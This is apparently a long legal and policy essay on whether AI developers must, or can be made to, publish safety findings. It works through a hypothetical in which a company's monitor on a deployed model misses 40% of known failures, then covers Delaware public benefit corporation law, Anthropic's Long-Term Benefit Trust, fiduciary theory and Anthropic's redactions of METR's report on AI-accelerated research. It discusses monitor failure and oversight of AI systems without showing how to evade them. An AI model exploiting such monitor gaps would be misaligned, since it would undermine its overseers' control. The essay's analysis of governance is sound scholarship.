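A plaintiff who meets the threshold still has limited options. Stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so someone who buys shares today generally can't challenge last year's refusal. Any damages usually go to the company, and most large companies shield their directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. Realistically, the most a stockholder could win is an order requiring the board to reconsider its decision properly.

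### The first ruling on directors' duties

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about the state's companies, issued its first written decision on these duties on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. Delaware had created the public benefit corporation thirteen years earlier.

It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower tried and failed to raise money in late 2024, and its debt terms required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January, according to the law firm Cooley. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held about $109 million of that debt and a quarter of the stock. They offered new loans, with a right to convert what MPower owed them into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would give the funds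 about 85% of the company.

Two of MPower's nine directors were Tilden Park's nominees, so the board set up a committee of three independent directors. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Other stockholders sued its members, arguing that they had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must try to get the best price reasonably available, which is called the *Revlon* duty after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this duty doesn't bind the directors of a PBC, because they must balance three interests and so cannot pursue only one. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than ordinary decisions, by checking whether the directors' balancing was within the range of reasonableness.

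Cook did not need to settle that question, because the safe harbour defeated the claim. The stockholders conceded that the three directors were disinterested. Their complaint concerned only the price, not the students or the company's mission. Morrison Foerster points out that the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe MPower's company type. The stockholders also did not argue that the deal was so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Cook equated that condition with corporate waste, an exchange too one-sided for any reasonable person to accept.

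Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) aptly calls the safe harbour a statutory business judgment rule. A stockholder would have great difficulty suing, whether they lost money because the board published an alarming paper or thought the board had betrayed its mission by hiding it.

Lawyers disagree about what directors must know. Cook wrote that plaintiffs must show that directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Morrison Foerster thinks this might let directors defend themselves by showing that they looked into any one of the three. If so, a board could study only the lost sales and then suppress the finding. Cooley reads the protection as depending on all three, which makes better sense of the statute, since directors can't balance interests they haven't examined. Both firms advise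 clients to record that the board considered all three interests.

That advice gives critics something to look for. Cooley notes that the court twice mentioned the plaintiffs' failure to request the company's records before suing. A stockholder with a proper purpose can demand formal board records without owning 2% or $2 million of stock. If the minutes showed that Anthropic's directors had discussed the monitor only in terms of revenue, that would be good evidence that the board hadn't done the required balancing. But if a manager refuses a paper and doesn't tell the board, there will be no board minutes about the decision.

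### Anthropic's board and the monitor

Suppose the company in the test case is Anthropic, and the researcher's paper does reach the board. Management estimates that publishing the 40% miss rate will cost the company $400 million in cancelled contracts.

The directors might start with the stockholders, who would lose the $400 million but might lose more if a customer found the problem independently. The people materially affected include the customers, who would check the model's actions more carefully if they knew, and anyone those actions might harm. Continuing to sell a model while its main safeguard misses two failures in five conflicts, on almost any reading, with the responsible maintenance named in the stated benefit. Other developers could also use the researcher's method on their own monitors.

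Anthropic's directors are legally safe if they vote to publish. According to Cooley, directors of an ordinary company may consider other groups' interests only as far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests. They could probably publish too, by arguing that honesty benefits stockholders financially in the long run. Anthropic's directors do not need that argument and can openly accept that stockholders will be worse off.

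If the directors vote to keep the paper secret, they are probably safe as well. They have read the same briefing and can say that revenue pays for the company's safety work. Anthropic made this argument in general terms in 2023, writing that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, which commercial success helps to fund. A judge might think this a poor reason to hide a miss rate, but avoiding a $400 million loss isn't waste. Concerns about helping attackers or revealing a trade secret would be even easier to defend.

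The vote would be open to challenge if a director planned to sell stock before the news came out, which would be a conflict of interest at any company, or if the directors had refused to hear how customers would be affected. The safe harbour covers only the directors' fiduciary duties, so it is no defence if silence turns the company's advertising or investor statements into half-truths. Outside such cases, Delaware law permits the board to publish even if that reduces profit, but almost never requires it to.

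### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2026, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. A monitor on a deployed model seems to fit that description, but the trust's actual powers are poorly suited to a dispute about a paper.

The trust's main power is to choose directors. It fills four of the seven seats, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. But in early October, loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four had been vacant since May. With that seat empty, the trust was not using its majority. The remaining directors were split three to three between the trust's choices and everyone else's, and the chief executive, Dario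 Amodei, could break a tie.

According to loops, the trustees are entitled to advance notice of some major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trust would presumably try to stop such actions through its directors. Bilanz goes further, describing a power to block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed by October 22. Neither account suggests that the company must notify the trust when it refuses a research paper. According to thesythesis.ai, the trust can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, which might reveal the miss rate if a report relied on the monitor.

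A trustee who heard about the paper could use the trust's information rights to request it, then raise it with the directors. The best directors to approach might be Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names them as the members of the board's safety and risk committee, and according to loops they hold two of the trust's seats. They could argue for publication, and the trust could replace directors who disagreed. No public document gives the trustees power to order publication themselves.

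The trustees' independence is also limited. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Morley and colleagues explain that they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. A trustee who opposed management over a paper might reasonably worry about not being reappointed.

### What stockholders can change

Anthropic warned ordinary investors in its filing that they will generally be unable to affect any vote. The co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote, including on shareholder proposals. The founders could therefore defeat a proposal that Anthropic disclose how many safety papers it refuses each year, even if every other stockholder supported it. Public stockholders would decide the matter only if most of the founders couldn't agree, because the founders' share would then be voted in the same proportions as the public shares.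 The special share lapses once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

The trust is less secure than its power over the board suggests. Anthropic says that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. This mechanism wasn't in the certificate in force before the listing when loops checked, so it is probably in the unpublished trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier raised the worry that outsiders cannot judge the trust's strength without knowing how stockholders can override it.

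If the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz believes, the employees' sympathies matter. Employees might well side with a colleague whose paper the company had blocked. But many of them own stock and would lose money if the finding were bad enough.

### A licence, a signal or neither

Lawyers who advise PBCs emphasise the freedom that the form gives directors. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude from the MPower case that a disinterested, informed board with a rational purpose should have significant protection. Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, so she has an interest in the form's success, but the ruling supports her conclusion. This freedom may matter most in a takeover, when a PBC's board could reject the highest bid if the bidder planned to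 close the safety research programme. Morrison Foerster calls this feature a "sweet pill", after the poison pills that companies use against hostile bids.

Investors and recruits might also take the form as evidence that a company is serious about its mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors could discount the stock because of it. A discount would have suggested that investors expected the mission to reduce their returns. Anthropic then priced its shares above the proposed range, and they opened 34% higher. Perhaps investors expect the mission to be good for business, or perhaps they don't expect it to constrain the company much; the price is consistent with both.

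Sceptics reply that nobody can enforce the mission. The statute supports this view because the public cannot sue over the balance, and the stockholders who can sue are the people most likely to lose money when a company publishes bad news. The plaintiffs in the first written decision were investors who wanted a better price, and nobody in the case argued for the students' interests.

As sceptics say, public benefit corporation status does not compel a company to publish. It does, however, let directors who already want to publish do so without inventing a commercial reason. Researchers therefore still depend on the directors' willingness to publish.

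### Fried's warning about mission guardians

A natural remedy is to give more power to people whose job is to protect the mission, but Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks this can harm both the investors and the mission. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes the argument that Fried and Idan Reiter make in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They count only three companies that have let mission guardians override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

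When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would end the licence of the company selling the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights. It later spun off its ice cream business.

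Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. Fried considers Anthropic's arrangement better because investors can end it. He expects the trustees to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans.

The argument raises a serious concern in the test case. If the trustees replaced two directors over the monitor paper and the share price fell sharply, stockholders might abolish the trust, and managers might stop commissioning studies that could start another such fight. Getting this one paper published could therefore leave the next researcher without a project.

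Three companies are not much evidence, though. Unilever's losses in those months also overlapped with its unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in January 2022, so the ice cream dispute didn't cause all of them. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have treated safety if its board had not fired Altman. The feature Fried praises in Anthropic's trust also has a drawback, because trustees who back off whenever investors object will also back off when investors want a finding kept quiet.

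His examples, however, suggest that investors would have much less reason to revolt against a trust whose only power was to release safety papers, after removing dangerous details. The guardians at both companies had drastic powers and used them on matters that threatened the whole business.

### Leaving the form

A company can stop being a PBC. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. By May 9, 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had given up the status. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, so for more than a year people could have believed that xAI still had a legal commitment to public benefit.

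Delaware has also made it easier to give up PBC status. Until 2020, converting into or out of a PBC required a supermajority of stockholders, and those who objected could demand payment for their shares at a value set by a court. Cooley reports that the state removed both rules that year. Now the board can propose the change and a majority of the voting stock can approve it, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires a larger vote.

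At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose the change if the trust had filled its seats. If they agreed to propose it, the founders' votes would be enough to approve it under the default rule. A listed company would at least have to hold such a vote in public. OpenAI Group would need to involve the Foundation and probably the attorneys general, but those terms aren't permanent either. Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify them should its structure keep it from getting a good price for its shares.

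### Writing a publication duty into a certificate

A company that wanted to bind itself to publish could do so under existing Delaware law. It could start by naming the publication of safety findings as a specific public benefit, but directors could still balance that benefit against other interests.

Section 366(c) lets a company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws require the benefit statement to be more frequent, public and based on a third party's standard. A developer could commit to reporting each year how many safety papers its researchers had submitted, and how many it had published, delayed or refused, with the reason for each refusal. In the test case, the company would have to either report one refusal on grounds of embarrassment or lie. The certificate could also use the exception in section 365(c) to treat a failure to balance the required interests as disloyalty, which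 would expose directors to damages.

The most effective clause would take the decision out of the balancing process. Delaware companies can limit their directors' powers in the certificate, so the certificate could say: "The corporation shall not prevent an employee from publishing a safety finding, except for details whose release would endanger security or reveal a trade secret. It shall give written reasons for any exception within 90 days." A company that blocked the monitor paper out of embarrassment would then breach a definite rule. A stockholder who sued over the breach would arguably not be enforcing the balancing requirement, and so might not need $2 million of stock. A researcher without stock would still need a matching term in the employment contract to enforce the rule.

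Such a clause would also need protection from amendment, or the company could delete it before the next damaging finding. At OpenAI Group, the Foundation could hold a veto over changes. Anthropic could give its trust a veto too, but this would be a new right, because the trust's stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

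## The argument from a fiduciary duty to humanity

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a certificate clause that obliges it to let researchers publish. But OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary holds power over another person's affairs and has to use it for that person's sake, as a trustee or a guardian does. Fiduciaries often have to volunteer bad news. If OpenAI is humanity's fiduciary, it may have a duty of candour that requires it to tell people what its safety researchers find, even when no advertising or securities law does.

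OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit in April 2018, so the Charter's statement that its "primary" fiduciary duty is to humanity may only have restated its directors' duty to a charitable purpose. But the word "primary" suggests that others have claims too, and that humanity's comes first. When OpenAI took on investors a year later, it announced that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the Charter first, even at the expense of their whole financial stake. Not For Private Gain quotes that announcement, along with Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

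The most natural reading is therefore that OpenAI should put humanity's interests ahead of investors' when the two conflict. This does not specify what OpenAI has to do for humanity. Anthropic's stated purpose has no equivalent sentence, so a critic has to argue from the role the company has taken on.

### What makes someone a fiduciary

In *Justifying Fiduciary Duties*, the legal theorist Paul Miller defines a fiduciary relationship as one in which one party exercises discretionary power over another's significant practical interests. By power he means authority, not strength or influence. An agent who signs a contract for you binds you by using a legal capacity that belongs to you. A landlord who can raise your rent may affect your life far more, but he isn't your fiduciary because he is only exercising his own rights.

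People usually become fiduciaries by consent, as when a client hires a lawyer. Parents are fiduciaries of their children by law, without the children's consent. In rare cases, a person can become a fiduciary just by undertaking to act for someone else. Miller's example is a doctor who gives emergency treatment to an adult who can't consent and has nobody to consent for them.

A fiduciary's central duty is loyalty. Miller argues that a fiduciary's power rightfully belongs to the beneficiary, so a fiduciary who uses it for personal gain or for a third party takes something that isn't theirs. Fiduciaries generally also owe care, meaning reasonable competence and attention, although lawyers disagree about whether to call that duty fiduciary. Many also owe candour. Under the Uniform Trust Code, which most American states have adopted in some form, a trustee must keep beneficiaries informed of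 the material facts they need to protect their interests.

The remedies for breaching a fiduciary duty are severe. According to a Jotwell review of Miller's work, the standard remedy depends on what the fiduciary gained, not on what the beneficiary lost. Suppose a court treated the company in the test case as its customers' fiduciary, and hiding the 40% miss rate had preserved $5 million in profit. The company might have to hand over that money even if the monitor's failures had harmed nobody.

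No court has recognised humanity as a beneficiary of these companies in this sense, which is why the argument is only quasi-fiduciary. Courts are wary of far smaller steps. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a fiduciary claim against the province of Alberta by residents of long-term care homes. It held that a fiduciary has to put a particular person or group ahead of everyone else, and that a government owes no such duty to the public as a whole. Attorneys general can enforce the OpenAI Foundation's charitable purpose, but they do so under charity law, with the deference to directors that it involves. The quasi-fiduciary argument is a moral one, which borrows the reasons behind fiduciary law and applies them where the law itself stops:

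1. The company claims to act for humanity.
2. It holds power over interests that matter a great deal to humanity.
3. Whoever claims to act for others, and holds such power over them, owes them loyalty.
4. Loyalty includes telling them about risks that the fiduciary has found.

It would follow that the company must disclose its safety findings, though it could do so in a notice of its own.

### Power that nobody conferred

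OpenAI clearly claims to act on humanity's behalf, since it chose the word "fiduciary" to describe its duty to humanity. Anthropic's position is less clear, because working for people's benefit is different from acting on their behalf. A drug company, for example, can sincerely exist to help patients without being any patient's agent.

The premise about power is harder to defend. It fails on Miller's definition, because OpenAI releases models under its own property rights and contracts and doesn't exercise anyone else's legal capacity. Miller (2019), in *The Identification of Fiduciary Relationships*, finds that definitions based on power are becoming more accepted, but that scholars mean different things by the word. Tamar Frankel, whom Miller cites in the earlier article, means any ability to make changes that affect the other person. A developer that decides when to release a model, and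 with what safeguards, has a lot of that ability. So does a carmaker, but carmakers don't claim to hold their power for humanity, and the argument applies only to companies that do.

The best support for the view that power nobody conferred can create fiduciary duties comes from theories of the state. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent start from the fact that states rule people who never agreed to it. Following Kant, they hold that nobody may simply impose their will on someone else, so a state's power over people is legitimate only if the state holds it on their behalf. The state's duties therefore come from its power, not from any agreement. They extend the argument beyond a state's own citizens. International law divides authority over the world among states, and they argue that each state holds its share partly in trust for everyone.

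In earlier work that Miller quotes, Fox-Decent wrote that fiduciary duties arise whenever someone unilaterally assumes discretionary power "of an administrative nature" over important interests that are especially vulnerable to that power. On this view, OpenAI couldn't avoid such a duty by arguing that nobody appointed it, although it might deny that selling software is administration.

But the Kantian argument is harder to apply to a company than to a state. People may have to accept a state they never chose, because without public authority nobody's rights would be secure. They have no similar reason to accept a private developer's power over them. If a company has too much power, the obvious remedy is to take some away, and calling the company a fiduciary could make its power look more legitimate than it is.

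The objection that humanity never appointed OpenAI as its fiduciary counts against the company's authority more than against its duties. In trust law, someone who manages a trust's property without being appointed becomes a trustee *de son tort* (a trustee through his own wrong) and is liable much as a real trustee would be. He can't defend himself by saying that the beneficiaries never consented. Similarly, OpenAI's self-appointment gives it no right to decide things for humanity, but OpenAI can hardly cite the lack of an appointment to avoid the duties of a role it claimed.

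### Eight billion beneficiaries

Beneficiaries often want different things. A trustee may have to invest for a widow who receives the income and for children who will later receive the capital, and trust law requires the trustee to be fair to both. In the test case, customers want to know the miss rate today, while people an attacker could use the model to hurt may prefer that the company repair the monitor first. Fiduciary law also considers outsiders. *The Morality of Fiduciary Law* (Miller, 2021) includes the interests of third parties and the public among the considerations behind fiduciary rules.

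With eight billion beneficiaries, though, a duty of impartial loyalty is close to an ordinary duty to act reasonably. It doesn't determine a single course of action, as a trustee's duty of loyalty to one orphan usually does.

Eyal Benvenisti argued in a 2013 article on sovereigns as trustees of humanity that a state may favour its own citizens, but must take foreigners' interests into account, hear them and give them reasons. He compared states to the owners of small apartments in a crowded high-rise, whose decisions constantly affect neighbours who have no say in them. If a developer owes humanity what Benvenisti thinks a state owes foreigners, it may refuse to release the monitor paper, but it owes the public a truthful explanation.

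Miller and Gold (2015) argue in *Fiduciary Governance* that many fiduciaries pursue an abstract purpose instead of the interests of particular persons, which makes long-running disputes about who the beneficiaries are unnecessary. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fit this description well because they run a purpose trust. The directors of both companies fit it more loosely.

Owing the duty to a purpose rather than to people helps a critic establish loyalty but makes it harder to establish candour, because nobody can keep a purpose informed. A trustee who hides material facts from a beneficiary wrongs that person, even if the trust's investments do well. A director who serves the responsible development of AI, by contrast, only has to ask whether publishing would advance it, and may honestly conclude that it wouldn't.

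### Customers as beneficiaries

A duty of loyalty to a company's users is easier to defend. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argues that online companies are "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, they invite trust and collect sensitive facts from people who depend on them and can't see how those facts are used. Balkin thinks they should therefore owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty. In a 2016 article with Jonathan Zittrain, he gave the example of a map service that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant, supposedly on the best route, because the restaurant paid for it.

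A customer in the test case depends on the company even more than that driver does. The model works inside the customer's accounts, where it may send messages or place orders in the customer's name. This power is close to authority in Miller's sense, since an order can bind the customer. Supplying the software doesn't by itself make the company the customer's agent, and its contracts probably disclaim that role. But the customer can't see what the monitor misses and has to rely on what the company reports.

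In a 2017 article on algorithms, Balkin argued that companies are fiduciaries only to their clients and users, not to humanity. He argued that they owe the general public a different duty, similar to a factory owner's duty not to pollute. His theory supports telling customers about a failing monitor. Other people could claim that the company should not harm them, but not that it owes them loyalty.

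Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the theory in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019. They argued that directors of a Delaware company already owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, so if the company makes its money in ways that hurt users, its directors can't be loyal to users as well. Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law even when this costs stockholders money, so a statute protecting users would take priority.

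That reply doesn't help with a duty to humanity, because no legislature has enacted one. OpenAI has a better answer than most companies, because it ranked humanity first in its Charter and has since accepted the mission-only rule on safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors have no such ranking to rely on.

Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would earn companies goodwill and distract legislators from stronger measures. A company would confirm that fear if it called humanity its beneficiary but decided alone what people may know.

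### What a fiduciary has to volunteer

Fiduciaries don't have to tell their beneficiaries everything. On Miller's account, loyalty is mainly a set of prohibitions that limit how fiduciaries carry out their task but don't compel them to carry it out. A ban on self-dealing doesn't obviously require fiduciaries to announce anything, so a duty to speak needs a further reason. In most professions, the reason is that the beneficiary has to make a decision.

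A surgeon must explain the risks of an operation before the patient agrees to it. Delaware directors must disclose all material facts when they ask stockholders to vote, but at other times they mostly just have to avoid knowingly misleading stockholders. The American Bar Association's ethics committee concluded in 2018 that a lawyer who makes a material error must tell a current client about it, but need not tell a former client. Even a trustee's broader duty under the Uniform Trust Code covers only the facts that beneficiaries need to protect themselves.

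The company's customers in the test case decide every day how much to let the model do unsupervised, so they need the 40% figure. The company's position is closest to the lawyer's, since it has found a serious fault in its own work while its customers still depend on that work. Most other people have no decision to make about this monitor, but they do decide, as voters and through their legislators, how strictly to regulate AI. For that they need findings of general importance, such as evidence that every developer's monitors fail this often, or that AI has started to speed up its own development.

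A duty of candour toward humanity is therefore more plausible for a few large findings than for most safety papers. But a company may also have the strongest reasons to keep those large findings secret.

### When loyalty requires silence

Some knowledge does more harm than good once everyone has it. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists had tested impure graphite, and their programme relied on scarce heavy water and never achieved a working reactor during the war. Historians dispute how much Fermi's silence contributed to that failure, but few people think he had a duty to humanity to publish.

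This objection is more serious than the usual point that danger can outweigh a duty to publish. A company that rightly breaks a promise still owes something to the people it made the promise to. But if publication would hurt humanity, a fiduciary loyal to humanity must refuse to publish, and owes humanity nothing for refusing.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the company should decide. A trustee who wants to buy a house from the trust can't do so merely because he honestly believes the price is fair. He needs the beneficiaries' informed consent, a court's approval or permission in the trust's terms, because his own interest makes his judgment unreliable. A developer deciding whether its rivals should see its research has an interest at least as strong, and humanity can't give informed consent.

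### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic gave this kind of reason in November 2026. It had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and figures on how Anthropic trains its models and divides its computing power among different kinds of training. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

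The public could read the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but according to the report, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

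There is a good case that Anthropic's reason was sincere. Its reluctance to publish work that makes AI more capable goes back to 2023, long before METR's visit. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, points out that the company's chief executive called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". A company that thinks AI is advancing too fast has good reason not to give its methods to five more companies.

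But the same silence protects Anthropic's lead. White's letter describes the missing material as "highly commercially sensitive" and liable to accelerate others, and no outsider could separate the two reasons, because any method that speeds up a rival is also worth money to Anthropic. The argument from humanity's interest is also incomplete if Anthropic keeps using those methods to speed up its own work, because secrecy then slows only its rivals, though that may well be good for humanity.

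The reason also applies more strongly to some kinds of information than to others. A rival could learn a lot from how Anthropic divides its computing power, but very little from an estimate of the overall speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate just under 2, thought this more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

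1.97 is less than 2, but the public version was more reassuring than the private one. The danger of helping rivals doesn't explain the difference. Knowing that the figure might exceed 2 wouldn't help anyone train a better model. It might spur a competitor to try harder, but Anthropic had already announced that the speed-up was significant.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

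### Who should judge the reason

Anthropic itself judged whether its reason for withholding information was good enough. METR had seen the evidence and had no competing product, but it couldn't overrule a redaction. Evaluators also don't always review such decisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, notes that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence and that METR hadn't reviewed whether omitting it was appropriate.

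Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White refused on December 4. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but wrote that this didn't rule out showing it to his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

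Byrne's point about confidentiality is strong. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so showing it the evidence wouldn't speed up anyone's AI development unless the evidence leaked. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, and perhaps about setting a precedent for dozens of other legislatures, but it would then need to explain why no secure arrangement would work. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose technical staff could read the evidence and advise the committee without giving it a copy. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

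Canadian law on medical records offers a model. In *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), a patient asked for her complete file, and her doctor withheld the parts that other doctors had written. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a doctor's fiduciary duty generally includes showing patients their records. The court accepted that loyalty can require withholding information, so a doctor may refuse if disclosure would harm the patient or someone else. If the patient challenges the refusal, the doctor must justify it to a court.

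A developer that says it stays silent for humanity's sake should have to persuade someone who can see the evidence and has no stake in the outcome. This requirement could make companies less willing to give evaluators access, since Anthropic shared its files with METR on the understanding that Anthropic controlled what was published. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all. But a confidential review of the redactions would threaten that access much less than a rule requiring publication.

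### Whether OpenAI has resigned

OpenAI's April 2026 principles no longer include the sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity. A trustee can't give up a trust just by ceasing to mention it. Under the Uniform Trust Code, trustees may resign with a court's approval or by giving 30 days' notice to the people the Code specifies, including the main beneficiaries. Trustees who resign remain liable for what they did in office and must protect the property until they hand it over.

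OpenAI hasn't given such notice. The older sentence is still in the Charter, which OpenAI Group has agreed to keep publishing, so its absence from the newer principles is at most a sign that OpenAI cares less about the idea than it did.

If OpenAI removed the sentence from the Charter too, the effect would depend on the source of the duty. A duty based only on OpenAI's words would probably no longer apply in the future, once OpenAI had given fair notice. On Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory, the duty comes from holding power over people, so OpenAI would have to give up that power, and there is no successor trustee to take it over. A critic who combines the two sources, as the four premises do, can say that OpenAI would also have to stop claiming to act for humanity, a claim that remains in its mission.

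The timing of a renunciation would also matter. American courts often refuse to let a law firm drop a client "like a hot potato" to take on a more valuable one with opposing interests. OpenAI would look much like such a firm if it renounced its duty to humanity just before selling shares to the public.

### Loyalty and the monitor paper

If the company refuses to publish the monitor paper out of embarrassment, it breaches even the narrowest version of the duty of loyalty, because it uses its control over what people know to protect its own sales. Its customers have the strongest complaint. The rest of humanity has a weaker claim to this one number, but can fairly expect an honest reason for the refusal.

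A loyal fiduciary could properly withhold the examples out of concern about attackers, and perhaps also withhold the miss rate for a few weeks while engineers repair the monitor. Meanwhile, the company could warn customers to supervise the model more closely without saying why. If the repair took a year, customers would spend that year exposed to a risk without knowing its size, and the company would need someone independent to confirm that secrecy was still protecting customers.

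In the trade-secret variant, the company might give Anthropic's reason, that publishing the monitor's design would accelerate its rivals. That reason fits a training method much better than a safeguard, because a rival that caught more of its model's dangerous actions would be safer, which is what a fiduciary for humanity should want. The company could answer that a better monitor might lead the rival to release a model it would otherwise have held back. This is possible, but if the company publishes the miss rate along with the design, rivals are unlikely to trust a monitor that misses 40% of known failures enough to release such a model.

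## Whether a company's duty gives its researchers a right to publish

Suppose one of these arguments succeeds, and the company in the test case must disclose that its monitor misses 40% of known failures. That doesn't mean the researcher who found this may publish it. The duty is the company's, and it is owed to customers or the public. A carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes must tell the owners, but the engineer who tested the brakes can't insist on announcing the fault at a conference.

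A company's duty would give its researchers a right to publish if nothing else could get the finding to the people who need it, because a duty to achieve a result includes a duty to take the steps it requires. But the company could put the miss rate in its own report, notify a regulator, or open its records to an outside assessor who then publishes. The argument therefore depends on how well these routes work when the company would rather keep the finding quiet.

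Even if they all failed, the researcher would hold the right for other people's sake, much as a journalist may protect a source for the sake of readers. She couldn't sell it back to the company in a severance agreement, but she also couldn't use it to publish results that nobody outside the company needs.

### What the published record shows

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted the papers on generative AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The study found 9,439 papers and, with the help of an OpenAI model, classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received credit only for its share of the authors.

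On this count, OpenAI published 64 papers and Anthropic 62 in just over five years, while the least productive of the six universities published 411. Safety in general took up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', but the companies published much less on what happens once a product is in use. Only about 4% of their papers touched on high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering, the subject closest to the monitor in the test case.

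Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have commercial reasons not to study or publicise problems with their products. That is plausible, but a count of published papers can't show it. The universities had no product to protect, yet reached only 6%, perhaps because they can't see the data. The count also leaves out system cards, the reports that developers release with new models, where a developer would be most likely to mention a monitor's miss rate.

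Complaints from individuals are more relevant, but there are few of them, and neither of the two below was about a failing safeguard. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 partly because he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He also said that some constraints on publishing are reasonable in industry and that he had helped to write OpenAI's. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing economic research on harms such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist, had told colleagues on leaving that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects.

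Google DeepMind, which has no nonprofit parent, has faced similar complaints. Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that it had toughened its internal review and put a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. A current employee told them the company had stopped a paper showing Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. A person close to the company said it did not block papers about security flaws. Strauss and colleagues, who cite that report, found that Google DeepMind's output fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024, but they also point out that it had changed from a pure research laboratory into a product maker.

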